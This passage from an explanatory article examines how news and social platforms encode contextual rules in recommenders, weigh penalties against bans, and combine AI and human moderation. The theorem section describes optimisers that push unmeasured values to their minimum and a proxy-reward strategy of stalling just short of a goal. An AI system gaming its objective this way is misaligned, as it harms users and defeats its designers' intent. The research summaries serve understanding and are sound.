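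*Modeling Behavioral Patterns in News Recommendations Using Fuzzy Neural Networks* (2026) proposes the reverse approach, in which software derives readable rules from readers' behaviour and editors then change them or adjust the thresholds at which they apply. The paper lists oversimplification and newsroom reluctance among the risks. Editors would also start from what readers already do and might not notice that a rule they need is missing.

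### Rules that nobody has written

A working rule applies at all hours and on every reader's page. An editor who removes a weather story by hand has to remember to remove the next one too. A written rule is also a record that colleagues can inspect, question and correct, whereas an editor's habits may be lost when the editor leaves.

The record is much less useful if nobody can tell when the rule was applied. When an article disappears from a list, an editor needs to know whether a rule removed it or the recommender gave it a low score. Kareem and colleagues recommend including a way to trace when rules take effect.

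Rules also depend on correct information about each article. Some of the organisations in the study use language models to write tags and other descriptions. If a model fails to tag an article as political, the rule against political titles won't remove it, and an engineer who checks the rule will see nothing wrong.

Newsrooms make other choices before any recommender is involved. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, some of whom used AI tools to find sources and research stories. They mostly treated gaps in the results as technical faults that better prompts or models would fix, not as limits on whose views reached the public. If these tools lead several reporters to the same few experts, a recommender rule that promotes variety can only choose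 among articles that quote the same people.

Newsrooms often discover the limits of such rules only after a mistake, so the largest gap is the rule nobody has thought of. The interviewees mostly looked for faults by hand, for instance by picking a few users and checking what the recommender gave them. One said they had no method to "entirely capture all things that could go wrong" and wasn't sure one existed. That person's organisation doesn't personalise its recommendations, so everyone who opens an article gets the same list of similar articles.

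## Which contextual constraints can be written as a formula

Newsrooms can easily write a rule that removes a storm warning after the storm, but a rule against linking an arson attack on a synagogue to Holocaust Memorial Day is hard to word. The storm rule needs only a clock and an expiry time. The other rule needs both articles and some understanding of why a newspaper would put them together. Other cases also differ in what a rule would have to take into account:

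| The constraint depends on | Case | Data a rule needs | Does the platform have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item alone | Imitation Peppa Pig cartoons on YouTube Kids | What happens in the story | Yes, but software has to understand it |
| Neighbouring items | Microsoft's poll beside a report of a death | What else is on the page, and what each item is about | Yes, once the software has put the page together |
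| The audience | Home videos of children offered to viewers of sexual videos | Who is watching, and why | Viewing history yes, age often only a guess, motive no |
| Accumulated exposure | Molly Russell's months of posts about depression and self-harm | How much this viewer has already seen on the subject | Yes, within one service |
| The moment | Storm warnings that outlast the storm | When the item appeared, and what has happened since | The time yes, the events only if someone supplies them |

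The cartoons are included for comparison, since a fault in the item itself isn't a contextual constraint.

Large platforms already hold most of the data they would need to limit accumulated exposure. When a user opens the feed, X's software loads a record of the posts it has served and the user has seen, and a separate part of the code sorts posts into categories. X could combine the two to count how many posts about dieting someone has seen this week. The published filters use the record to avoid showing the same post twice, not to count posts by subject. Even a good count would be incomplete, because Russell used both Instagram and Pinterest, and neither company could see what the other had shown her.

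Platforms have less complete data on the audience. X also loads the user's IP address, which gives a rough location, but no platform has a reliable record of who lost a son on Friday. A local news site could use location to hide the swimming feature from everyone near the river. This is crude, but an editor does much the same by pulling the feature for all readers, because the editor can't identify the boy's family either.

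Many cases depend on several contextual constraints at once, so a platform has some choice about which to base a rule on. YouTube couldn't know why someone was watching a child's home video, but it did know that the previous video was sexual. A rule based on that alone would have prevented many of the worst recommendations.

### Filters, penalties and bans

A recommender can combine scores and constraints by looking for the list L with the highest value of

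V(L) = Σ s<sub>i</sub> − Σ λ<sub>c</sub> b<sub>c</sub>(L, u, h, t)

The first sum adds the scores s<sub>i</sub> of the items in the list. In the second, b<sub>c</sub> is the number of times the list breaches constraint c, given the viewer u, the items h that the viewer has already seen, and the time t. The penalty for each breach is λ<sub>c</sub>.

Software can't compare every possible list, because there are about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> ways to choose ten posts from X's 1,700 candidates, even ignoring order. Recommenders therefore take shortcuts, such as building the list one item at a time.

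The simplest shortcut is to check each item separately, but a filter that does this can't forbid only the combination of two items. Suppose the report of the drowning and the swimming feature are each acceptable without the other. The filter should pass both, and because its result for each item doesn't depend on the rest of the page, it also passes them when they appear together. It can prevent the combination only by rejecting one of them everywhere, including on pages where it would do no harm. A more accurate filter would not help, because this one already classifies each item correctly on its own.

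A rule applied to only two posts at a time can't limit a viewer to five posts about dieting a week if any two of them are acceptable together. Enforcing that limit also requires the viewer's history.

Content moderation often considers each item separately. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task as estimating the probability that a piece of content violates a policy. Its example prompt includes the content and an account's name, biography and stated country, but nothing about the viewer or the neighbouring posts. A model could therefore classify every item correctly and still allow two posts that are acceptable separately but not side by side.

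A formula can penalize showing two stories together, but a high enough score can outweigh the penalty. Suppose a page has room for two stories, and the penalty for showing a report of a drowning with a feature about the river is 0.3. The report scores 0.9 and a story about the council's budget scores 0.5, so a page with those two totals 1.4. If the feature scores 0.7, pairing it with the report totals 0.9 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.3, and the software chooses the budget story. If the feature scores 0.9, the total is 1.5, and the software shows the feature beside the report. A drowning is likely to make more people click on a story about the river, so the penalty may fail just when the newspaper needs it.

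The penalty also doesn't determine which of the two stories should be dropped. If the feature with swimming tips scores 0.9, the report of the boy's death 0.8 and the budget story 0.6, the highest-scoring page pairs the feature with the budget story, for a total of 1.5. Either page with the report totals 1.4, so the software would keep the swimming tips and drop the news of the death. An engineer can prevent this by giving the report priority, but only after noticing the problem.

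Facebook had trouble with penalties that reduced a post's score by a percentage. According to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post article based on leaked documents, Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software classified as bad. A few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after the cut. Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content* cites an internal report from October 2019, which warned that even a 90 per cent cut would not hold back posts that other parts of the system had amplified hundreds of times. After that cut, a post amplified 300 times would still have 30 times its original score.

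According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, updated in July 2025, how much Meta demotes a post may depend on how often the poster has broken the rules and on the degree of confidence. Neither factor measures how far the post ranks ahead of competing posts.

With a penalty of 0.3, the platform breaks a constraint whenever doing so adds more than 0.3 to predicted engagement. That is sensible for a mild preference, such as showing fresher articles, but no number of clicks would justify a poll on how a young woman died. A penalty's effect can also change by accident, for example halving if a new model doubles all the scores.

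An absolute ban is like an infinite penalty that no score can outweigh, but it also blocks acceptable links, such as one from the synagogue report to an interview with a survivor.

Facebook faced a similar choice over "deep reshares", posts that reach a user through someone who isn't a friend or follower of the original poster. Its staff estimated that demoting them all could significantly reduce misinformation. Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked the documents, said the company didn't adopt the proposal because it would have reduced the amount of content on the platform. Facebook's spokesman told Bloomberg that the company did use such demotions, but only rarely, because they also affected harmless posts.

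Banning a pair of items usually does much less harm to recommendations than banning an item outright. Banning a video removes it for everyone, but if the platform bans only a combination, the recommender can fill the place with the next candidate and show the blocked video on another page. If the blocked item scores 0.70 and the next one 0.69, the page's score drops by only 0.01. A platform with hundreds of candidates can therefore be strict about combinations with little loss, even if many of those it blocks would have been fine. The loss is larger for a small newspaper with only one good related article.

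### A theorem about omitted values

Penalties and bans protect only what someone has thought to include. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens to everything else when a system optimizes an incomplete objective for as long as it can.

In one model, the world is a set of attributes that people value, and more of any attribute is always better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. A designer gives the system a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes. The system then raises its proxy score until it reaches the maximum, or keeps raising it without limit.

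The first result is that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the system would not have settled yet, because it could still improve its score by reducing that attribute and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because the other two are harder to measure. With invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute, the result looks like this:

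| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy score rises throughout. Overall value also rises at first, so a company that judged the system by its early results would be pleased, but value then falls below where it started.

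The second and main theorem shows when the loss can be much worse. Roughly, it requires that any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall to a very bad level. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes overall value below any given level. Diminishing returns are one common reason for this. The first gains in revenue may be worth some lost diversity, but each further gain is worth less and each further loss of diversity does more harm.

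Updating the objective helps because the best proxy depends on each attribute's current sensitivity. Sensitivity is the value gained from a little more of an attribute, divided by the resources this uses up. In the example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, revenue and engagement quality have a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to choose the first two. Midway, all four sensitivities are equal. If revenue and engagement quality reach 6, their sensitivity is 0.08, while diversity and well-being have fallen to 3.7 and have a sensitivity of 0.13. The designers should then switch the proxy to diversity and well-being.

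Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a designer who repeatedly chooses the most sensitive attributes will keep increasing overall value until the sensitivities are too close to tell apart. This holds only if the system wastes nothing, meaning it reduces an omitted attribute only to increase one in the proxy. The system must also change the world slowly enough for the designer to respond. If it can waste resources freely, the only safe choice in the worst case is to turn it off immediately.

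They also consider a system that improves its proxy score while holding every omitted attribute constant. This also prevents the loss, but the system would have to protect values that nobody has specified. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the theorem among works that suggest a third approach, limiting how hard a system optimises.

Recommenders fit several of these assumptions well. A screen has room for few items, users have limited time, and companies have optimised measures of engagement for years while leaving out values that are harder to measure. Facebook, for example, was slow to update its reaction weights. From 2017, its ranking algorithm counted an emoji reaction such as "angry" as five likes. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and low-quality news. When Facebook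 eventually set the weight of "angry" to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence.

According to one of the documents that Nieman Lab describes, the change did not affect how active users were. In the theorem's final state, improving an omitted value always lowers the proxy. Facebook's recommender was evidently far from that state, so the company could remove some of the harm without losing activity. Real recommenders often optimise less completely than the theorem assumes, because engineers keep changing them, their predictions are imperfect, and users can leave.

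The model also assumes that the designer can see the current state and knows how much each attribute matters, which is more information than companies usually have. In 2019, YouTube's managers didn't know which families' videos the recommender was grouping together, so they had no reason to update anything. The designer in the model also has a single set of preferences, whereas users, advertisers and the company want different things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to later work.

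Contextual constraints fit the model least well. Diversity and well-being can rise or fall gradually, but placing a poll beside a report of a death is a single event that barely changes any average. A designer could follow the theorem's advice perfectly and still publish that page. The assumption that more is always better is also doubtful for diversity, since a bad combination of items can be more varied than a good one.

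An objective can go wrong by rewarding an intermediate step as well as by leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward of this kind can be enough to ruin the result. Suppose reaching a goal earns 100 points but takes 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 points a step. If the proxy also gives 5 points for every step spent just short of the goal, the highest-scoring strategy is to stay there for ever. The example is deliberately extreme, but a recommender that earns points for every click has a similar incentive to keep people looking for something good without ever finding it.

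### How well language models read context

Language models can now apply a long written policy to text and pictures. Many arguments for human editors assume that machines can't read context, which was a fair description of the software that paired the synagogue fire with Holocaust Memorial Day but is now too strong. Several recent studies have compared language models' decisions with people's.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models given the written policy of the social network Bluesky could judge 4,000 posts that the researchers had labelled by hand. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model found 67 per cent of those that broke the rules, compared with 12 per cent for Bluesky's own system. Of the posts the model flagged, 55 per cent broke the rules. Bluesky's system flagged very few posts in this sample, but all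 of them broke the rules. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines completeness and accuracy, the model got 0.60 and Bluesky's system 0.22. These figures are rough because only about 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the rules.

When Majumdar and colleagues added specific rules and exceptions to the short definitions, the models flagged about half as many posts and agreed better with the human labels. A keyword filter can't use exceptions in this way. The models saw each post on its own, though, and the researchers point out that whether a reply is rude may depend on the conversation around it. The test therefore shows that models can recognise fine distinctions within a post, but it doesn't show whether they can judge a whole page.

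Editorial criteria are closer to what a front page needs. In *Public Service Algorithm*, eight language models and a panel of editors from European public broadcasters rated the same 30 articles for depth, diversity, relevance across borders and attention to the future. The two best models each picked four of the editors' top five articles. The study reports this overlap as 75 per cent, although four out of five is 80. Three other models matched only two. A random choice would have matched fewer than one on average, so even the weaker models had learned something relevant. Newer models would probably do better than these, which date from 2024, but 30 articles are too few to show how a model would perform on a year of news.

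Models do worse when the text leaves out a fact they need, such as who wrote it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted groups sometimes use among themselves with pride or affection. No system agreed reliably with annotators from those groups, and all did worst on language from Black communities. The annotators answered assuming that the author belonged to the group, which a platform often can't know. The systems included fairly old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so a newer model might do better. But no model can determine from the text alone whether a sentence is friendly or hostile when that depends on who wrote it.

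Explicit definitions of the two uses also changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. This supports Turk's argument in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) that a policy in a prompt can't fully govern what a model does. The same could be said of a handbook given to a new editor. A newsroom can correct both the model and the editor by checking their decisions, but a model's good explanation doesn't prove that it followed the policy.

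Judging what is worth publishing seems harder than finding it. In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini accurately extracted examples of how people were using AI from articles, reports and press releases. A reporter found the language model less useful for deciding which examples deserved a story. It overrated technically new but vague ideas and underrated less sophisticated projects that were already affecting people. This is one reporter's experience with models from 2025, and a clearer instruction to prefer concrete projects might have helped.

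### What better reading would not solve

Models that read better would help with any constraint whose relevant facts are in the items, as with the synagogue link or the poll beside the report of a death. A good model could check a finished page of ten items by reading all 45 pairs. One of the smaller models in the Bluesky study judged about 49 posts a minute. At that speed, 45 pairs would take nearly a minute, which is too slow for a personal feed but fast enough for a front page that every reader shares. Faster models and more computers would reduce the delay.

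A model can't use facts about readers that nobody has recorded, however well it analyzes an article. It could interpret a report of a boy's drowning perfectly and still have no data showing that the next reader is his aunt. A platform could try to infer the relationship from her messages or searches, but many people would object to a company tracking bereavement, even to spare their feelings. It may be better to treat every local reader as someone who might know the family.

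Unwritten rules are another obstacle, because editors often can't state a standard until they see a case that breaks it. *Editorial Alignment* (2026) describes a workshop in which encyclopedia editors drew up instructions for an AI system. The researchers had the editors do real editorial work and explain their decisions, rather than make general statements about accuracy and nuance. The resulting standard had five core values, and the method called for an order of priority where the editors couldn't agree on how to handle conflicting entries. The editors in *Public Service Algorithm* worked from short definitions, but the models needed longer ones with examples. Writing a rule for software can therefore be useful in itself because it makes editors say what they had taken for granted, though the rule still covers only the cases that came up.

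Even when editors write a rule down, they may apply it differently. The panel in the European study agreed very well on depth, with a reliability score of 0.94 out of 1, but less well on attention to the future, which scored 0.75. These scores measure the reliability of the panel's average, so they don't show the large differences between individual editors. One editor's ratings for diversity averaged 0.18 and another's averaged 3.2, though not all the editors rated every article. A model that matches the panel's average therefore applies a different standard from either editor's.

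Moderators disagree too. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation decisions from 24 communities on Reddit, which is run largely by volunteers. About one case in seven was disputed, meaning at least two moderators, human or automated, had decided it in opposite ways. Trolling was about twice as common in disputed cases as in the rest, because it depends on what the author intended. Language models also did worse on disputed cases. But Alipour and colleagues counted the last decision as correct, so a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with the first moderator. Most of the communities were political or controversial, and calmer ones might have fewer disputes.

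The Bluesky researchers met the same problem when two models labelled a post differently. Two of the researchers reviewed these posts and chose the better label for each. Their agreement was only 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance, although the labellers had reached 0.81 on the full set of posts. When informed people disagree this much, there may be no correct answer for a better model to give, and someone has to choose which standard to apply.

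Software can't take responsibility for that choice. In *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), an editor who uses AI tools told the researchers that "you are still the last one to make the decision". That editor can look at the text before adding it to Wikipedia. With a recommender, it is harder to tell who is responsible. An editor may write the policy, a model may estimate a 40 per cent chance that a pair of stories breaches it, and an engineer may have set the software to block only pairs above 50 per cent. The pair then appears on the page, although neither the editor nor the engineer decided to put it there.

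## Human review before content reaches a large audience

A platform with millions of uploads has to decide which ones people should check, and when. Snapchat and TikTok both base this decision partly on popularity. Software lets a new video start spreading, and moderators review it if it attracts enough viewers, ideally before most of its potential audience has seen it.

Reviewing content before it reaches a large audience puts limited staff time where most of the viewing happens. It is also the closest large platforms come to a newspaper's practice of having someone read each page before it is printed, although some users have already seen the content before staff review it.

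### When moderators step in

In September 2026, Snap, which owns Snapchat, described how it reviews videos for Spotlight, the app's public feed of short videos. AI and other software check each video before the recommender may distribute it, and keep checking it while it spreads. After "a certain number of views", moderators review the video "before it is given the opportunity to reach a large audience".

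In August 2023, Snap wrote that human review happened once a video "gains more viewership". In a version from April 2026, Snap didn't mention views and said only that moderators reviewed a video before the app could recommend it to a large audience. The versions may all describe the same practice, but a reader of the April text could easily think that no stranger saw a video before a moderator did.

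According to Snap's *Content Recommendation Eligibility*, a video can stay on the app without being eligible for recommendation beyond friends and subscribers. Snap may also withhold "sensitive" videos from minors, new users or people in certain countries. For example, a clip of beach volleyball in swimwear can go to most users, but one of somebody posing in swimwear in a bedroom may not. For users who can still be shown sensitive videos, Snap tries to limit the "overall density" of those videos, but it doesn't specify the limit.

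TikTok videos can reach a moderator in several ways, including through automated screening. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) explains that software checks every video before it appears, removes clear violations, publishes videos in which it finds nothing wrong, and passes doubtful ones to moderators, who decide whether to publish them. The Korea Times' *Inside TikTok's transparency center* (2026) describes doubtful cases such as a bottle of kombucha that looks like alcohol or a religious symbol that looks like an extremist logo.

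A published video can still reach a moderator if users report it or if it becomes popular. TikTok says its systems "may send videos with a high number of views" for another check against its rules. The company can then remove the video, or leave it up but keep it out of the For You feed, where most recommendations appear.

Neither TikTok nor Snap says how many views trigger a review. A threshold of 1,000 would give much better protection than one of 100,000, but would need far more staff. Neither company says whether it counts views worldwide or by country, so a video in a language with few speakers might reach most of its potential audience without a review. TikTok says only that popular videos "may" be reviewed, so it is unclear whether moderators see all of them, and it doesn't say whether a video continues to spread while it waits. Snap implies that it holds back wider distribution until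 a moderator has decided, but doesn't say how long videos wait.

Companies have a good reason to keep the exact threshold secret, because spammers who knew it could stay just below it by spreading copies over many accounts. The companies also don't publish the share of popular videos that moderators reject, although that reason doesn't apply to it and it would be the most useful figure for judging these schemes.

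### A million videos a day

Suppose a platform receives a million videos a day, and 100 of the videos break a rule. A classifier catches 95 of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900, or 9,999 videos. Moderators then have 10,094 videos to check, of which under 1 per cent break the rule.

The platform could instead have moderators check the 10,000 most-watched videos, which in this example draw 80 per cent of all views. If breaches are as popular as other videos, only about one of the 100 will be in this group. But because a few videos get so many views, that one breach accounts on average for 80 per cent of the views that all 100 would receive. At three minutes a video, the options compare as follows:

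| What moderators check | Videos | Hours | Eight-hour shifts | Breaches among them | Share of all views of breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 6,250 | 100 | 100% |
| Flagged videos | 10,094 | 505 | 63 | 95 | 95% |
| Most-watched videos | 10,000 | 500 | 63 | About 1 | 80% |
| Flagged and most-watched | About 20,000 | 1,000 | 125 | About 95 | 99% |

In this example, checking flagged videos works better than checking popular ones for the same effort, even if only views matter. This assumes that the classifier catches 95 per cent of breaches and that those it misses are no more popular than the rest. But uploaders who are good at fooling a classifier may also be good at attracting viewers, so checking popular videos is a useful second defence. It can also catch new kinds of breach that the classifier was not trained to find.

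Moderators need to review the flagged videos. If the software blocked all of them automatically, it would remove about 105 harmless videos for each real breach. A classifier with a higher threshold for flagging would make fewer of these mistakes but miss more breaches.

The number of views is a poor guide to some kinds of harm. If a pupil posts a humiliating video of a classmate, 300 views may include everyone in their school year. The video would never come near the 10,000 most-viewed videos, and the classifier may not detect the cruelty in it.

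The table also assumes that a platform can identify the most-watched videos in advance, but it has to wait until a video passes a threshold number of views. Suppose the threshold is 5,000 views and a video would get 80,000 in a day. If the recommender pauses the video at the threshold and a moderator rejects it, the review prevents 75,000 views. If the video instead keeps spreading at 20,000 views an hour during a two-hour wait for review, rejecting it prevents only 35,000.

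TikTok's figures for South Korea suggest that most removals happen before this stage. The Korea Times reports that TikTok removed more than 254,000 videos there in the first quarter of 2026, and that 84.4 per cent of these had 100 views or fewer. The other 40,000 or so had more than 100 views. The figures include only the videos that TikTok found and removed, so they don't show how many breaches it missed.

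### What a reviewer of one video misses

The pool video of Christiane's daughter had 400,000 views on YouTube, so a moderator would probably have seen it if popularity triggered review. A moderator who saw only the video would have approved it. If the platform held popular videos back for review, the approval would have released it to an even larger audience.

To notice the problem, the moderator would have needed to know how people were finding the video. A short summary might have been enough, such as "60 per cent of views came straight after a sexual video". The summary could use totals, so the moderator wouldn't have to see what any particular person had watched. The moderator would also have needed a suitable remedy, such as an option to stop recommending the video to strangers without deleting it.

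TikTok avoids part of this problem with a rule that keeps videos by anyone under 16 out of the For You feed. The rule works only if TikTok knows the creator's age, and it doesn't cover videos of children that parents post from their own accounts.

Reviewers can't easily judge accumulated exposure from a single post. A moderator who approves a sad post can't tell that it will be the fortieth one a girl sees that week. Editors who check a newspaper's related links can at least see both the article and the one it links to.

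### How often people and software make mistakes

The example assumes that moderators never make mistakes, but people are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling airport X-rays. They reported in *Nature* in 2005 that the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the pictures did. Breaches make up about 1 per cent of the flagged videos in the example, so moderators who missed the same share would let 28 of the 95 through. Trained moderators watching videos might do better or worse than volunteers in a laboratory.

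If moderators wrongly judged only 2 per cent of the 9,999 harmless videos to be breaches, they would remove about 200 of them, more than twice the number of real breaches in the queue.

Some apparent errors are disagreements between reviewers, like those among the people who labelled children's cartoons and among the moderators on Reddit. A second reviewer can catch a careless mistake but can't settle a dispute over what the rule means.

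Reviewers may also rely too much on the software. In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task. Students with a mostly reliable automated aid missed more of the events that the aid failed to point out than students with no aid. TikTok's software marks suspicious objects in video frames so that moderators can work faster. A moderator in a hurry might look at the marked frames and miss an insult in the soundtrack. If the software has already cleared a popular video, the video may carry no marks, and the moderator may expect to find nothing wrong. These risks are only inferred from the flight study, and moderation differs a great deal from flying a simulated plane.

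Transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) give error figures for software but no matching ones for moderators. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that eight platforms gave for the second half of 2025. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. Precision is the share of flagged items that really break a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the software finds. The last row shows the classifier from the example:

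| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, except adverts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| Invented classifier | 99.0% | 0.9% | 95% |

High accuracy means very little when breaches are rare. A program that approved every video in the example would be 99.99 per cent accurate but catch no breaches. Facebook reports accuracy that rounds to 100 per cent, yet by its own figures its software misses nearly half the breaches. YouTube's recall is very low and far from the 99.96 per cent it reports for adverts, so the company probably measured something different from the others. All of these figures come from the companies themselves, so they can't be used to rank the platforms.

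Appeals provide a partial check on moderation decisions. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users in the EU appealed through the platforms' own procedures. Euronews (2026) reported that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes over moderation, overruled platforms in 70 per cent of 1,400 cases in which they had left up posts that users reported as hate speech. Neither rate can be applied to all moderation decisions, because people are more likely to appeal if they think they have a good case.

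In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) propose using appeals to estimate a platform's minimum error rate for removals. They count each successful appeal as a mistake the platform has admitted, and divide the number of successful appeals by the number of removals. The result is a minimum however few people appeal, but it is too high if some reversals weren't corrections, for instance because the user supplied new evidence. All three work at Meta, and their paper is purely theoretical.

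Snap's *Avrupa Birliği* (2026), the Turkish edition of its EU transparency page, covers automated scanning for images of child sexual abuse. In 2025, Snap took action in 61,774 cases and later overturned 1,012 of them, which was 8.26 per cent of the cases users appealed and 1.6 per cent of all cases. The reversals include any that followed a change of policy, so the true minimum error rate may be slightly lower. Even 1.6 per cent is worrying because a mistake can wrongly link someone to child abuse.

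The same calculation for TikTok gives a result that the company ought to explain. According to Social Media Today, TikTok told the EU that 97.6 per cent of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct, which implies an error rate of 2.4 per cent. In the first quarter of 2026, TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide and restored 8.8 million, or 4.8 per cent. The two rates would match only if about half of those restorations were for reasons other than correcting mistakes. The comparison doesn't prove that TikTok's claim was false, because the figures cover different periods and regions, some of the restored videos may have been removed in an earlier quarter, and moderators made a few of the removals.

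Appeals don't always get a careful review. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, describes in *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* how TikTok penalised one of its videos and rejected its appeal without a meaningful explanation. The charity asked whether any person had watched the video. After the charity complained publicly, TikTok reinstated the video in April 2026 and called the decision a moderation error.

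### Languages

A moderator who doesn't speak a video's language can judge its images but can't recognize a joke or threat in its speech. TikTok says it moderates in more than 70 languages. In autumn 2024, it had 634 French-language and 597 German-language moderators in the EU, according to Euronews (2024). The number of German-language moderators had fallen from 837 a year earlier. Over the same period, the number of moderators who checked profiles and photos and weren't assigned to a language rose from 413 to 1,508.

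TikTok sends videos to moderators by language, not by region, so cutting moderators' jobs in one country can affect users anywhere who speak the same language. Snap's moderators cover all the official EU languages, according to Digital Policy Alert. Automated detection accounted for only about 0.87 per cent of Snap's action against hate speech in the EU in the second half of 2025, which suggests the company relied heavily on user reports.

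The EU asks platforms to report the accuracy of their software in each of its 24 official languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram reported it for all 24, while X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead, so a single figure for Belgium could hide a system that works well in French but badly in Dutch.

AI may help most with languages for which a company has few or no human reviewers. Mediafax's *Cine va decide ce este permis pe Facebook și Instagram* reports Meta's claim that its newer systems understand 98 per cent of the languages people use online, compared with about 80 languages before. A system can understand a post and still misjudge it, but for a language such as Maltese, mediocre automated review may still be better than no review.

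### The people who watch the videos

Reviewing content can harm the people who do it. HuffPost Greece's *Meta* describes the legal action that former moderators in Kenya took against Meta after working for its outside contractors. They said they had developed post-traumatic stress disorder and other serious problems after reviewing extremely graphic material for as little as $1.50 an hour. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that doctors had diagnosed the disorder in more than 140 of them. Because these moderators were suing over the work, the figure can't show how common the disorder is among all moderators, but employers should know without such data that watching killings all day is dangerous.

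The choice of what to review affects how much of this material each moderator sees. In the example, a moderator who checks flagged videos finds about three real breaches every two shifts, while a moderator who checks the most-watched videos might work for two or three months without finding any. The second job is much easier to bear, but the X-ray experiment suggests that boredom also leads to mistakes.

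Automation has spared moderators some of the worst videos. TikTok says the number of videos its moderators removed for shocking or graphic content fell by 60 per cent during 2024, as software took over more of them. Meta plans to use AI for "repetitive reviews of graphic content", according to Social Media Today's *Meta replaces moderation staff with AI, expands access to AI support bot*. Sparing moderators this material is one of the strongest arguments for replacing human review, and it doesn't depend on the software being more accurate than people.

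### Replacing moderators with AI

In August 2025, TikTok announced it would cut several hundred of its roughly 2,500 jobs in Britain, along with moderators in parts of Asia. Mezha's *TikTok звільняє сотні модераторів через впровадження ШІ* reported that TikTok wanted to concentrate the work in fewer places and reduce moderators' exposure to graphic content. The announcement came while staff in London were preparing to vote on unionizing, although the timing alone doesn't prove that TikTok wanted to prevent it.

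More than 400 trust and safety staff left the London offices that year. In July 2026, TikTok announced about 300 further job cuts in Ireland, according to Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare*. Moise (2026) noted in *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical* that the company also promised hundreds of new specialised jobs in Dublin.

According to Drecksler (2026), TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, 41 per cent fewer than the 6,354 it had in October 2024. It had added 64 since the previous half-year. Software made 94.1 per cent of the removals without human review.

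In March 2026, Meta said it would use more advanced AI once the systems "consistently perform better than our current methods", and would rely less on outside contractors over the next few years. People would still design and evaluate the systems and decide critical cases, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Zee News' *इंसानों से 13% कम गलतियां!*, which relays a Financial Times report, says language models had already taken over about half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers. For some kinds of content, Meta aimed to cut human involvement by up to 95 per cent by the end of the year.

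Meta says that accuracy is the reason. The Financial Times reported that Meta also expected to save billions of dollars a year while it spent heavily on AI infrastructure. Both reasons may have motivated the company.

In Meta's tests, the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and caught 10 per cent more violations. This is the most direct evidence that replacing people with these systems might improve moderation. The result is plausible, since tired people make many errors. But the published claims don't include the number of decisions, the kinds of content or who judged the mistakes. The average can also improve while results get worse for some users. Suppose people make 900 mistakes in English and 100 in other languages. If AI cuts the English mistakes to 720 but raises the others to 150, the total falls by 13 per cent, from 1,000 to 870, but users who don't write in English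 are worse off.

*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, quotes Meta staff who said that the AI moderation tools struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and wrongly removed legitimate posts. They described "skeleton teams" after some groups were cut by half or two-thirds. HuffPost Greece adds that one employee had several times tried to discuss a problem with a moderation team and found that the team no longer existed. These staff have a reason to dislike the new system because they are losing colleagues, but they also see mistakes that outsiders can't.

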